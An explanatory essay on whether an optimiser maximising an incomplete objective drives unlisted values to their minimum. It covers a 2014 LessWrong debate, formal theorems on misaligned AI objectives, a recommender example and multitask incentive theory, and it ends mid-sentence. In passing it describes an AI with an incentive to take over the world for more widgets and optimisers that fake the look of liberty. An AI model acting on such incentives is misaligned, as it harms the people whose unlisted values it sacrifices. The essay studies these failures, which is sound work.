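# Whether Maximising One Social Value Sacrifices the Others

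## The dispute and its terms

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for the option that scores highest on its objective. Examples include a government pursuing a growth target, an AI system that chooses plans according to a written goal and, roughly, a market. No written objective mentions everything people care about. The dispute is about what happens to the other features of a society when a capable optimiser maximises one feature, or a short list of them.

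One view is that, because resources are finite, an optimiser will take them from whatever its objective omits and spend them on whatever it includes. The opposing view is that the things people value depend on each other, so an optimiser that let the unlisted ones decay would damage its own target. For instance, it is hard to keep a population educated while letting it fall ill. Both positions appear in a 2014 comment thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of AI.

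### The post

The thread is in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. Suppose people could inspect descriptions of possible future worlds and choose the one they liked best. They would judge each world by their values, their first impressions, some summary statistics and any clever checks they could devise. Even combined, these criteria would be far simpler than a world, so a terrible world could pass the inspection. Armstrong calls a world a *siren world* if a malicious designer has made it look irresistible to hide the misery in it. A *marketing world* is a possible world optimised to look good to whoever inspects it, with faults that are a by-product of that optimisation and need not involve malice.

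Armstrong ties this to *Goodhart's law*, the maxim that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it the target. He proposes searching less hard, for instance by picking at random among the worlds that seem good enough, or by choosing only among the outcomes of 25 yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions give about 33 million worlds, which he thought were probably too few to include a marketing world. The commenters mostly argued about whether the remedy's underlying assumption is right, namely that the world scoring best on what people specified will tend to do badly on what they left out.

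### The exchange

One commenter challenged that assumption. The world that scores highest on the criteria people managed to write down is probably not the best possible world, but it need not be a bad one. If the criteria are people's best estimate of what is good, the top-scoring world may still be their best bet. Armstrong needed a reason to expect the score and the real value to diverge, and he argued that maximising the score takes effort and energy that could have gone elsewhere. For example, if the criteria count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

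The LessWrong user PhilosophyTutor, whose comments are collected in *All of PhilosophyTutor's Comments + Replies*, did not think that maximising one social value would usually sacrifice the others. In their view, a world chosen only for its low abortion rate would almost always also have little sexually transmitted disease, unwanted pregnancy, poverty, sexism and religiosity, because all of these go together. PhilosophyTutor accepted that a malevolent AI could deliberately build an exception, but didn't expect exceptions to arise on their own.

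Armstrong answered that the request would produce a world with no conception, or possibly no humans. Another reply argued more generally that the existence of worlds with plenty of both a specified good and an unspecified one does not show that the world with the *most* of the specified good has plenty of the other. A correlation across ordinary cases need not hold at the maximum. Even a perfect correlation among the societies people have actually lived in would not refute this, because none of those societies has reached an abortion rate of zero by having no pregnancies.

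PhilosophyTutor replied that the wording was easy to fix by specifying a low percentage of conceptions ending in deliberate abortion, in liberal societies where birth control and abortion are freely available. This repairs the example but weakens the claim, because it adds a free society with contraception on demand to the list, and that is roughly the sort of thing the package was supposed to produce without its being listed. The weaker claim is still not trivial. It holds that once the list contains the main values (PhilosophyTutor named wealth, liberty, education and happiness, among others), an empty world can no longer satisfy it, and the remaining values should come along with the listed ones.

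Armstrong said that the missing conceptions were only an illustration, and that the target in a marketing world is persuasion. He argued that such an optimiser will remove actual liberty wherever doing so improves the appearance of liberty, and that the more closely it controls the inhabitants, the better it can make their world look. PhilosophyTutor had in mind a list of actual values rather than their appearance, and objected that discreet but total control is incompatible with liberty, which obviously belongs on the list. Both can be right, because by this point Armstrong was discussing how a society looks and PhilosophyTutor was discussing what it contains.

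PhilosophyTutor objected more generally that the scarcity argument assumes a sufficiently advanced AI can set every aspect of society independently, at any level. But a society consists of humans, who have to cooperate to bring it about. This takes time, and physics and human nature limit what is possible. An AI told to design a car for speed, efficiency and durability won't produce one shaped like a brick, even if nobody mentions aerodynamics. A genie might make a brick-shaped car equally efficient, but only with extra work. Similarly, a society built for freedom, education, a just distribution of wealth and sexual equality should come out close to optimal on crime and unwanted pregnancy. PhilosophyTutor argued that an optimiser can't "dump-stat" some values (a role-playing game term for leaving them at the minimum and spending the points elsewhere) while efficiently raising all the rest.

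One reply to PhilosophyTutor's car comment, a single sentence long, offered a way to get the brick after all: first get rid of the air, by some means that the measure of efficiency leaves out. It sounds flippant, but it is a good objection. The drag on a moving car is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2\, C_d\, A$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $A$ the frontal area and $C_d$ a number that depends on the shape. Shape enters only as a multiplier of $\rho$. Take $\rho$ close to zero and a brick does as well as a teardrop. So the link between speed and streamlining was real, but it rested on a condition that a strong enough optimiser could change. The rider about efficiency matters too. Pumping away the atmosphere would presumably cost far more energy than streamlining saves, and the trick pays only if the objective doesn't charge for it. (The objective doesn't mention breathing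 either.)

The car analogy has another weakness. Streamlining is a means to speed, and few people would miss it if speed came some other way, but people want liberty and freedom from poverty for their own sake. The example shows that an optimiser will supply an unlisted feature as far as that feature serves the target. It doesn't show how far liberty serves any other goal.

The thread then turned to whether an AI would know what liberty is. PhilosophyTutor thought it odd to imagine people solving the enormous problem of building a superhuman AI but not the much smaller one of explaining an ordinary word to it. Armstrong replied that understanding the word is pointless unless the AI is also motivated to act on it. He agreed that all-powerful genies are a poor model and proposed scaling down the AI's power to see how the problems change, but added that an AI might need to be all-powerful only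 in comparison with humans. This proposal is probably the most useful part of the exchange, because much depends on what the optimiser can do.

### An orchard with two fruits

In the fruit example, an optimiser has ten hectares of land, and each hectare grows one load of either apples or bananas. Bananas are the *specified target*, the feature or short list of features that the optimiser is instructed to maximise. Apples are an *unspecified value*, something people care about that is not part of the objective.

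The *feasible set* contains all the states that resources, physics and, for a society, human nature allow. In this orchard, it is every combination of $a$ loads of apples and $b$ loads of bananas with $a + b \le 10$. Its *frontier* is the line $a + b = 10$, where nobody can have more of one fruit without giving up some of the other. The set includes many states with a decent amount of both, such as five loads of each. The state with the most bananas has ten loads of them and no apples. The *floor* for apples, the lowest level they can fall to, is zero. If one hectare held apple trees that nothing could clear, the floor would be one load. The fruits are *substitutes* here, meaning they compete for the same resources.

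Now let the apple trees shelter the bananas from the wind, so that with $a$ hectares of apples each remaining hectare yields $1 + sa$ loads of bananas:

$$b(a) = (10 - a)(1 + sa)$$

The number $s$ measures how much the shelter helps. Shelter makes the fruits *complements* to some degree, meaning that more apples make bananas easier to produce. Starting with no apples, switching a small area from bananas to apples loses one load of bananas per hectare and adds shelter worth $10s$ loads per hectare, so it raises the banana harvest only if $s$ is above 0.1. At $s = 0.05$, every apple tree helps the bananas around it, but the best plan for bananas still has no apple trees. At $s = 0.25$, the best plan has three hectares of apples and yields $7 \times 1.75 = 12.25$ loads of bananas, against 10 with no apples.

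PhilosophyTutor in effect claims that societies resemble the orchard with strong shelter. This view is coherent but less comforting than it sounds, because beyond three hectares of apples, each additional apple tree reduces the banana crop, and people who would have liked five hectares get three.

The equivalent of removing the air here is a wall that takes up one hectare and shelters the rest of the land as well as three hectares of apple trees did, so that trees would add nothing. If the optimiser works out how to build one, it can plant the other nine hectares with bananas and get 15.75 loads. The wall enlarges the feasible set, but the optimiser again grows no apples.

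| Orchard | Most bananas with three hectares of apples | Most bananas with no apples | Cost of dropping the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shelter | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Trees give shelter ($s = 0.25$) | 12.25 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Trees give shelter, and a wall is possible | 12.25 | 15.75 | −3.5 |

The last column gives the *cost of dropping a value*, which is how much of the specified target the optimiser loses by removing an unspecified value. If the cost is negative, the optimiser achieves more of the target by removing that value.

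### Three questions

The people in the 2014 thread were arguing about at least three things at once:

- Does the best state for the target lack the other values?
- What does dropping those values cost the optimiser?
- What does their absence cost people?

The examples of the apples and the world without conception bear on whether the best state lacks the other values. PhilosophyTutor's remark that an efficient brick would take extra work is about how much the optimiser loses by removing them. The questions are connected, since an optimiser that finds the true maximum will not drop a value entirely if doing so reduces the target. But the size of the loss also matters. In the sheltered orchard, dropping the apples reduces the harvest of 12.25 loads by 2.25, a bit under a fifth. An optimiser that accepts any plan within 20% of the best could therefore end up with no apples. So could one that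 found an invention, like the wall, that raised the harvest without apples by more than 2.25 loads but raised the harvest with them only a little.

The *loss to people* is how much worse the outcome is, by their full set of values, once the unspecified value is gone. The table alone doesn't show this loss, because it depends on how people value the two fruits, even when the land and the optimiser's choice stay the same. Compare the sheltered orchard at its best (three loads of apples and 12.25 of bananas) with the walled one (15.75 loads of bananas and no apples). If people care only about the total amount of fruit, the wall has left them half a load better off. If they value the fruits by multiplying the quantities, so that either is worthless without the other, they have lost everything.

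Armstrong argued that the top-scoring world would lack something and concluded that it would probably be bad, which requires a premise about how much the missing thing matters. PhilosophyTutor argued that neglecting a value would be inefficient and concluded that people would also get something close to the best society on the other axes, which requires a premise about how much of each value efficiency demands. Removing liberty might barely lower an optimiser's score but harm people enormously. Removing streamlining from a car would greatly reduce its performance in air, though hardly anyone values streamlining for its own sake.

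## How limited resources drain what the objective omits

The orchard without shelter illustrates a general claim about optimisation. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to a discussion at Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where people get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want.

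The extreme can be at either end of the scale. The online encyclopedia entry *Edge instantiation* describes an objective that counts smiles. The solution with the most smiles also has the smallest ones, presumably because a tiny smile leaves more material for others. This happens because the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the edge of what is possible, unlike the smiles people had in mind, and not because the word "smile" was vague and the optimiser happened to pick an odd reading.

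Russell wrote "often", but it isn't obvious how often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields $10^{60}$. An AI that maximises widgets therefore has a reason to take over the world, while one that only has to make 15 could apparently make them and leave everything else alone.

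But suppose random events disturb production, and the AI's score is $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number of widgets. Its expected score is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v] - 15)^2$$

An average of exactly 15 makes the second term zero. The first term, the variance, still rewards the AI for making the output more predictable, for instance by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. So an objective with a modest target for output can also give the AI an extreme target, zero variance. The incentive to pursue it may be weak, because each further reduction in variance may bring only a tiny gain and a real objective might penalise the effort.

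### A budget and a floor

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which "often" becomes "always". In its model, a human gives a robot an objective and the robot changes the world. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with each attribute.

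The human can't write all of this down, so the robot's objective includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. These form the specified target, and the other $L - J$ are unspecified values. The robot's score is also continuous and rises with each specified attribute. The robot gets no other information about the human's preferences.

A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$ and no attribute is below its floor, $b_i$. The function $C$ measures how much of the available resources a state uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so having more of anything people value uses more resources. In the orchard without shelter, $C = a + b - 10$ and both floors are zero.

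The robot starts at some initial state and moves through feasible states until its score is arbitrarily close to the highest possible, or keeps raising the score without limit if there is no maximum. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the robot's route, so the results don't depend on which optimisation algorithm the robot uses.

### Where the omitted attributes end up

Theorem 1 concerns the case in which the robot's path settles down:

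> If the state converges to some point $s^*$, then every attribute missing from the objective is at its floor there: $s^*_k = b_k$.

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute $k$ is above its floor at $s^*$. Lowering it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ frees some of the budget, because $C$ is strictly increasing. Because $C$ is also continuous, the robot can use the freed budget to raise a listed attribute $j$ by some small $\delta$. This raises the score, which depends on $j$ but not on $k$. A feasible state therefore scores higher than $s^*$, so a robot that maximises its score would not have settled at $s^*$.

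In the 2014 thread's terms, the best state for the target does lack the other values, or has as little of them as the world allows. Removing them always improves the target, so the robot will remove every unit of an omitted attribute that it can, however small the gain from the last one.

This proof doesn't use the human's utility function, so the theorem can't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". People may care only slightly about the omitted attribute, or they may be perfectly comfortable with it at its minimum.

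### When people end up worse off

Theorem 2 brings the human's utility in. Optimisation is *u-costly* if pushing the robot's score to its limit takes the human's utility to $u$ or below. (If the score only comes near its limit from time to time, the definition requires utility to keep returning to about $u$ or lower.) The theorem joins two statements and proves that each implies the other:

> The set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact for every $u$.
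>
> For every $u$, every objective of the kind described above and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the floor $b_k$ is below $B$.

*Compact* here means closed and bounded. Continuity makes the set closed, so the substantial requirement is that it be bounded. For any standard of living, however low, the states that meet it and are achievable with the available resources must fit inside a finite box, ignoring the floors for now. This means that nobody can keep cutting one valued thing to get more of another without eventually falling below the standard. More money can make up for some loss of liberty, perhaps a large one, but not an unlimited one.

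If the collection fits in a finite box, one of its states has the highest score the robot can reach while people still meet the standard. From there, if the floor is low enough, the robot can cut an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase a listed one. Its score is then higher than any score compatible with the standard, so a robot that raises its score as far as it can will harm people by leaving them below the standard.

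For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the collection is unbounded. They construct an incomplete objective and a path along which the robot drives its score to the limit while people's utility keeps returning to the chosen standard. So if people can accept trading one attribute for another endlessly, harm is not guaranteed.

In the theorem, one first picks how bad an outcome to consider and then finds a floor low enough to produce it. In any particular world, though, the floors are already set, so utility can't fall below what people get when every attribute is at its floor. The paper's introduction claims that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human "arbitrarily worse off". That is stronger than the theorem, unless the floors can be arbitrarily low. An early version of the supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), named compactness alone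 as the key criterion. The published paper adds the low floor as a second one, which is an improvement because much of the dispute about what an optimiser would do to society is about how bad things could get.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

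The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. For illustration, let revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares of these values add up to 100. Suppose the system then raises revenue and engagement together, lowers diversity and well-being together, and always uses the whole budget.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Specified target | Total value |
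|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective benefits people for the first half of the process. Anyone checking on the system during that time would see the target and the total value rise together. The total value then starts to fall, while the target keeps rising exactly as before.

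The trade-off between diversity and revenue worsens because the attributes are squared, so each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the one before. At the start, giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough resources for seven times as much revenue. When all four attributes are at 5, the exchange is one for one. By the time revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, each small gain in revenue takes seven times as much diversity, but it still raises the system's score.

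Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the relevant quantity the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \bigg/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$$

This sensitivity is roughly the utility people get from the next unit of resources spent on attribute $i$. In the example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, which is 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and about 0.07 for an attribute at 7. Moving resources from an attribute with low sensitivity to one with high sensitivity helps people, and moving them the other way hurts people. The incomplete objective gives the system no reason to stop when the sensitivities are equal.

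In the last row, the target rises by 1%, from 14 to 14.14, while the total value to people falls by 1.86, almost a third of the whole fall from the peak. If the designers had stopped the system at 99% of the maximum, people would have been about as well off as at the start.

The outcome also depends on how many attributes the objective lists. If the system maximises the sum of $J$ of the four attributes, each listed attribute ends at $10/\sqrt{J}$ and the total is $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every possible pair and found that each eventually leaves people below their starting point, as it does here. But a list of three takes people from 16 to 17.3, so they end up better off even though one thing they value has gone to zero. Whether the optimiser does harm also depends on how well off people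 were at the start. If they had started at 20, any incomplete list would have made them worse off.

The example can't illustrate unlimited loss. Because the budget counts squares, lowering well-being to −3 would use as many resources as raising it to 3, so the system gains nothing by going below zero. (This also means $C$ is not increasing for negative values, so the example fits the model only from zero upwards.) With a list of two, the worst possible result is 14.1, so a catastrophic loss would need some other cause.

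### How bad the bottom is

In a simpler example, 20 units of a resource are divided among four features, and the objective includes only two of them. Raising any feature by a given amount takes the same amount of the resource. The optimiser keeps the two omitted features at their minimum and splits the rest of the resource equally between the two included ones. The table compares three ways the value people place on a feature might depend on its share of the resource.

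| Worth of each feature | Equal split, 5 units each | Omitted features get 0.01 each | Omitted features get 0.0001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Square root of its share | 8.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Natural logarithm of its share | 6.4 | −4.6 | −13.8 |

In the top row, people lose nothing. Value and cost are both additive, so a unit is worth the same wherever it goes. The total therefore stays at 20 even though the optimiser has emptied two of the four features, as Theorem 1 predicts. The compactness condition fails here because, if shares could go below zero, one could subtract any amount from one feature, add it to another and still have a total of 20.

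The square root introduces diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. This is enough to make people now lose more than a quarter of the total. But the loss is limited, because a feature with no resources is worth zero and can't be worth less, so lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly changes the result.

With the logarithm, the value of a feature falls without limit as its share approaches zero. Each time the floor drops by a factor of a hundred, people lose another 9.2 units of value. In the last such drop in the table, the optimiser causes that loss to raise the combined worth of the two listed features by about 0.002. This case meets the condition in Theorem 2 if the attributes are the logarithms of the shares, since a logarithm has no lowest value. It comes closest to what people fear from an AI whose objective omits something essential, like breathable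 air, where the last little bit is worth more than any amount of something else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of conditions that guarantee compactness, and with it the result. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, explains them in everyday terms. First, each attribute has diminishing returns, which tend towards zero as the attribute grows. Second, an extra unit of any attribute always requires at least some minimum amount of resources. Third, the resources an attribute requires and the utility it adds do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Together with sufficiently low floors, these conditions make using the AI worse than not using it.

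The requirement that costs be independent rules out by assumption much of what PhilosophyTutor believed about societies, such as that a free and educated population takes fewer resources to keep prosperous. But the requirement belongs only to this set of sufficient conditions, and neither theorem needs it.

### Naming everything and weighting it badly

The model covers only objectives that leave attributes out, so it doesn't show whether including every attribute would solve the problem. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) criticises this narrowness in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which examines when maximising a proxy does harm. An objective could depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people actually value.

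Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their *tradeoff proxy* rises with every attribute people care about, but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. An optimiser of such a proxy always ends up on the frontier of the feasible set, or negligibly close to it, so it wastes nothing. They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy will drive people's utility to a given level or below if and only if some point on the frontier gives them utility that low.

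In their example, an AI runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but reduce satisfaction. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves the most meals possible and customers get no satisfaction at all. Some objective that increases with both attributes is highest at exactly that point.

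If the recommender system's objective includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, revenue ends up at almost 10 and the others at 0.1 each, for a total value of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 people got when the objective weighted revenue and engagement equally and left out diversity and well-being. A very small weight is practically an omission, so including every attribute in the objective doesn't guarantee a better result than leaving some out.

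Two things limit this result. It describes what some badly weighted objective would do, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown such objectives to be likely. It also depends on the shape of the feasible set. Maximising an objective that rises with every attribute can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier. They call such a shape possible but "not terribly natural". A badly weighted objective that includes every attribute will more typically lead to a poor state than to the worst one.

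### Does everything people value use up resources?

Four reviewers assessed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The published reviews contain some sharp doubts about whether the model describes anything real.

One reviewer found the mathematics correct but thought the results followed mostly from the assumptions, especially that utility and cost rise strictly with every attribute. To show this, the reviewer restated each result in plain English, which made Theorem 2 look like nearly a tautology. The reviewer also called the setting not "particularly natural" and too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem, but raised the score to 7 after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to present the ideas with a linear utility function and a convex constraint. The recommender example in the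 published paper has that form.

The theorem covers every incomplete objective in the model. Another reviewer undersold it by calling it obvious that one could construct examples in which an incomplete objective leaves the user much worse off. The same reviewer called it unjustified to assume that utility rises strictly with each attribute. People may have enough of some things, but this matters less than it seems, because Theorem 1 doesn't involve the human's utility and the argument for harm in Theorem 2 uses only the continuity of that utility and the compactness condition.

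A third reviewer welcomed the paper as a formal version of Russell's statement but objected mainly to its remedies, which were to hold the omitted attributes constant or let people revise the objective over time. This was partly because choosing which attributes to list would require already knowing people's true utility function. The remaining reviewer rejected the premise of an AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, because no system in 2020 could, and doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences. The doubt about preferences remains reasonable, though the objection about general-purpose systems is now much weaker.

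Of the assumptions the reviewers questioned, the most important here is that $C$ is strictly increasing, meaning that raising any valued attribute uses more resources. The proof of Theorem 1 begins by lowering an omitted attribute to free resources, so its first step fails if lowering that attribute frees none.

The assumption also implies that if a state is feasible, so is any state with less of one attribute, down to the floor, and the same amount of all the others. For example, if a rich society with good schools and some liberty is possible, then so is a rich society with equally good schools and no liberty. PhilosophyTutor denied this, objecting that nobody can set each aspect of a society independently. The theorems do not refute that objection, because they assume that any attribute can be lowered without changing the others.

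Some valued things clearly do compete for resources. Land that a government keeps as wilderness can't also grow wheat, and an hour of leisure is an hour not worked. For others it is less clear. It may cost nothing for people to have a friendly word for their neighbours, and an optimiser that gains nothing by removing a costless thing has no reason to remove it. (It has no reason to protect it either.)

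Some valued features also help to produce the target, as apple trees do in the sheltered orchard. With shelter of $s = 0.25$, the budget is

$$C(a,b) = b - (10-a)(1+0.25a)$$

and its slope with respect to apples is $0.5a - 1.5$. This is positive only above three hectares of apples, the number that gives the largest banana harvest. Down to that point the argument behind Theorem 1 goes through. It stops there, although the floor is zero.

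## How valued features can support one another

If most of the things people value support one another, an optimiser with an incomplete list of them will still preserve much of what the list leaves out.

The argument for this is stronger than the car analogy suggests, because it doesn't require every value to support every other. If wealth, health and education are on the list, liberty survives as long as it does enough for any one of them, even indirectly. Friendship may add nothing directly to a factory's output, but people with friends may be readier to trust strangers, and trust makes trade cheaper. Almost any goal someone might set for a society has so far needed people to carry it out, and people work badly when they are ill, ignorant or frightened. An optimiser therefore has some reason to look after them, whatever it is maximising.

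PhilosophyTutor wrote in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that a "rising tide" of education, enlightenment, wealth and egalitarianism lifts most of the important boats at once. Country data can show how closely these goods have risen together. Why they rise together matters just as much, because the reason determines what would stop them from doing so.

### Inputs, shared causes and meanings

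Education is an input to wealth if people who know more produce more. An optimiser that maximises wealth will then pay for schools without being told to, up to the point where more schooling would cost more than it adds. It will no longer have this reason to fund schools if it finds a cheaper way to get the same effect. It may also underfund them if it doesn't take this effect into account. For example, a government that underestimates what schools do for the economy may close them and end up poorer.

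Two features can also rise together because they have a *shared cause*. Suppose a government has ten units of money, and each unit it spends on schools prevents two crimes and three cases of disease. If it can spend only on schools, crime and disease fall together, and a government told only to reduce crime will prevent 20 crimes and, as a by-product, 30 cases of disease. If it can also spend on curfews, and each unit prevents three crimes and no disease, it will move all its money to curfews and prevent 30 crimes and no disease. Schools would still reduce both, but preventing disease never helped to prevent crime, so the government prevented disease only while it had no better way to reduce crime.

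Much of PhilosophyTutor's package seems to consist of features that share a cause. Sex education and good clinics, for example, presumably reduce both abortions and sexually transmitted diseases, but a low abortion rate doesn't itself stop anyone from catching a disease. A correlation alone can't establish whether one feature supports the other or something else supports both. An optimiser loses something by sacrificing an unlisted feature only if that feature supports a listed one.

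The third kind of link is one of meaning. Liberty excludes total control by definition, so no invention can produce a free society under total control, just as none can produce a married bachelor. Of the three kinds of link, only this one holds however powerful the optimiser becomes.

This holds only for the meaning that the objective contains, though. An essay in The New York Review of Books discusses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. On one reading, negative freedom concerns interference by other people, while positive freedom concerns what a person can achieve given all obstacles, whatever their cause. If a controller could overrule everyone at any moment but used this power to help them get what they wanted, their world might do well on positive freedom, but PhilosophyTutor would presumably not call it free.

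When one valued feature includes another by definition, the second is also less of a bonus than it seems. If liberty is on the list and includes freedom from total control, then that freedom is already on the list. And liberty doesn't by definition guarantee friendship or clean air.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Economists have a standard model of what happens to the work nobody measures. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed it partly with a dispute about schools in mind. Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected them to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography classes answers to the statewide test, which neglects the basic skills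 too.)

In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which a test measures, and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. $C(t_1, t_2)$ is the teacher's personal cost of this effort, after subtracting any pleasure in the work. The school pays a fixed wage plus $\alpha$ for each point on the test. Scores equal $t_1$ plus random noise, so the teacher does best on average by choosing the efforts that maximise $\alpha t_1 - C(t_1, t_2)$.

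Write $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the cost of a little more effort on each task. If the teacher does some of both, then $C_1 = \alpha$ and $C_2 = 0$ at the best choice. The teacher works on basic skills until the extra cost equals the reward, and on thinking skills until a little more would no longer be worth doing for its own sake. From these two conditions one can work out how the teacher responds to a higher reward:

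$$\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha} = \frac{C_{22}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}, \qquad \frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = \frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}$$

The double subscripts show how these extra costs change as effort rises. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are positive because each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and the shared denominator is also positive. So a higher reward always increases effort on the tested task. Its effect on the untested task depends on $C_{12}$, which measures how much work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other.

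If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes in the teacher's costs, perhaps because both take hours from the same day. The reward then draws effort away from thinking skills. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements, perhaps because fluent readers are easier to teach to argue, and the reward increases effort on both.

For an illustration, let the teacher's cost be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + c\,t_1t_2 - 3t_1 - 3t_2$$

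so that $C_{12} = c$. The last two terms represent the teacher's enjoyment of teaching. Each cell in the table gives effort on the tested task and then on the untested one.

| Reward per point | Substitutes ($c = 0.5$) | Unrelated costs ($c = 0$) | Complements ($c = -0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| 1.5 | 4 and 1 | 4.5 and 3 | 8 and 7 |
| 3 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 10 and 8 |

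The left-hand column fits the resource argument, and the teacher has stopped teaching children to think by the time the reward reaches 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot could likewise always cut an omitted attribute and use the freed resources on its target. In the right-hand column, however, a teacher who cut back on thinking skills would make the tested skills harder to teach, and so would earn less for the same effort.

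These numbers depend heavily on enjoyment. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will do some of the untested work without payment, which is reasonable for teachers but not for an arbitrary optimiser. If we remove the last two terms of the cost, the agent cares only about the reward. With a reward of 3 and complementary tasks, it puts 4 units into the tested task and 2 into the untested one, because the second makes the first easier. If the tasks are substitutes or their costs are unrelated, it puts in 3 and 0. With unrelated costs, the teacher who enjoyed the work still put 3 units into thinking skills whatever the reward. So people with some goodwill will keep doing the untested task as long as it doesn't make the tested one harder, but an indifferent optimiser will do it only if it makes the tested one easier.

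The school, knowing all this, can choose the reward. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what the school gains from a little more effort on each task. If the teacher does some of both, the best reward is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of untested effort that the school loses for each extra unit of tested effort, so the numerator is the gain on the test minus the value of what the teacher stops doing. When the tasks are complements, the ratio is negative, the subtraction becomes an addition, and the school should reward scores more strongly than if the tasks were unrelated. The denominator adjusts for risk, making the reward weaker when the test is noisier. In it, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk and $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the noise in the scores.

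Suppose the test has no noise and the school gains 2 from a unit of either kind of effort. In the example, the best reward is 1 if the tasks are substitutes, 2 if effort on one makes the other neither harder nor easier, and 3 if they are complements. If the tasks are substitutes and the school instead gains 4 from a unit of effort on thinking skills, the best reward is zero. Above 4, the best reward is negative, so the school would be paying for bad scores. Teachers could presumably produce bad scores without effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in such cases the best reward can be zero even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

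In their most extreme case, the agent minds only the total amount of effort, not how it is divided between two tasks, so any reward for one task drives effort on the other to zero. They apply this to builders who remodel people's homes. Suppose a job is worthless without care and courtesy, which nobody can measure. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all his effort into speed, so the owner does better to pay a fixed price. This may be why such contracts seldom include bonuses for punctuality, even though late builders are common and a great nuisance.

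Most of the article assumes that the two skills are perfect substitutes in this way, so it is hardly a defence of PhilosophyTutor. But its model implies that such a defence must show that teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach. The teacher's choice depends on the effort the teaching takes, not on whether the two skills are more valuable to the school together than apart. Likewise, even if people find wealth worthless without liberty, a wealth-maximiser will supply liberty only if it makes wealth easier to produce.

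### Freedoms that reinforce one another

Whether liberty does anything of the kind is a question about societies. The economist Amartya Sen (2000), in *Development as Freedom*, makes perhaps the best-known case that it does. He distinguishes five kinds of freedom that serve as means to development:

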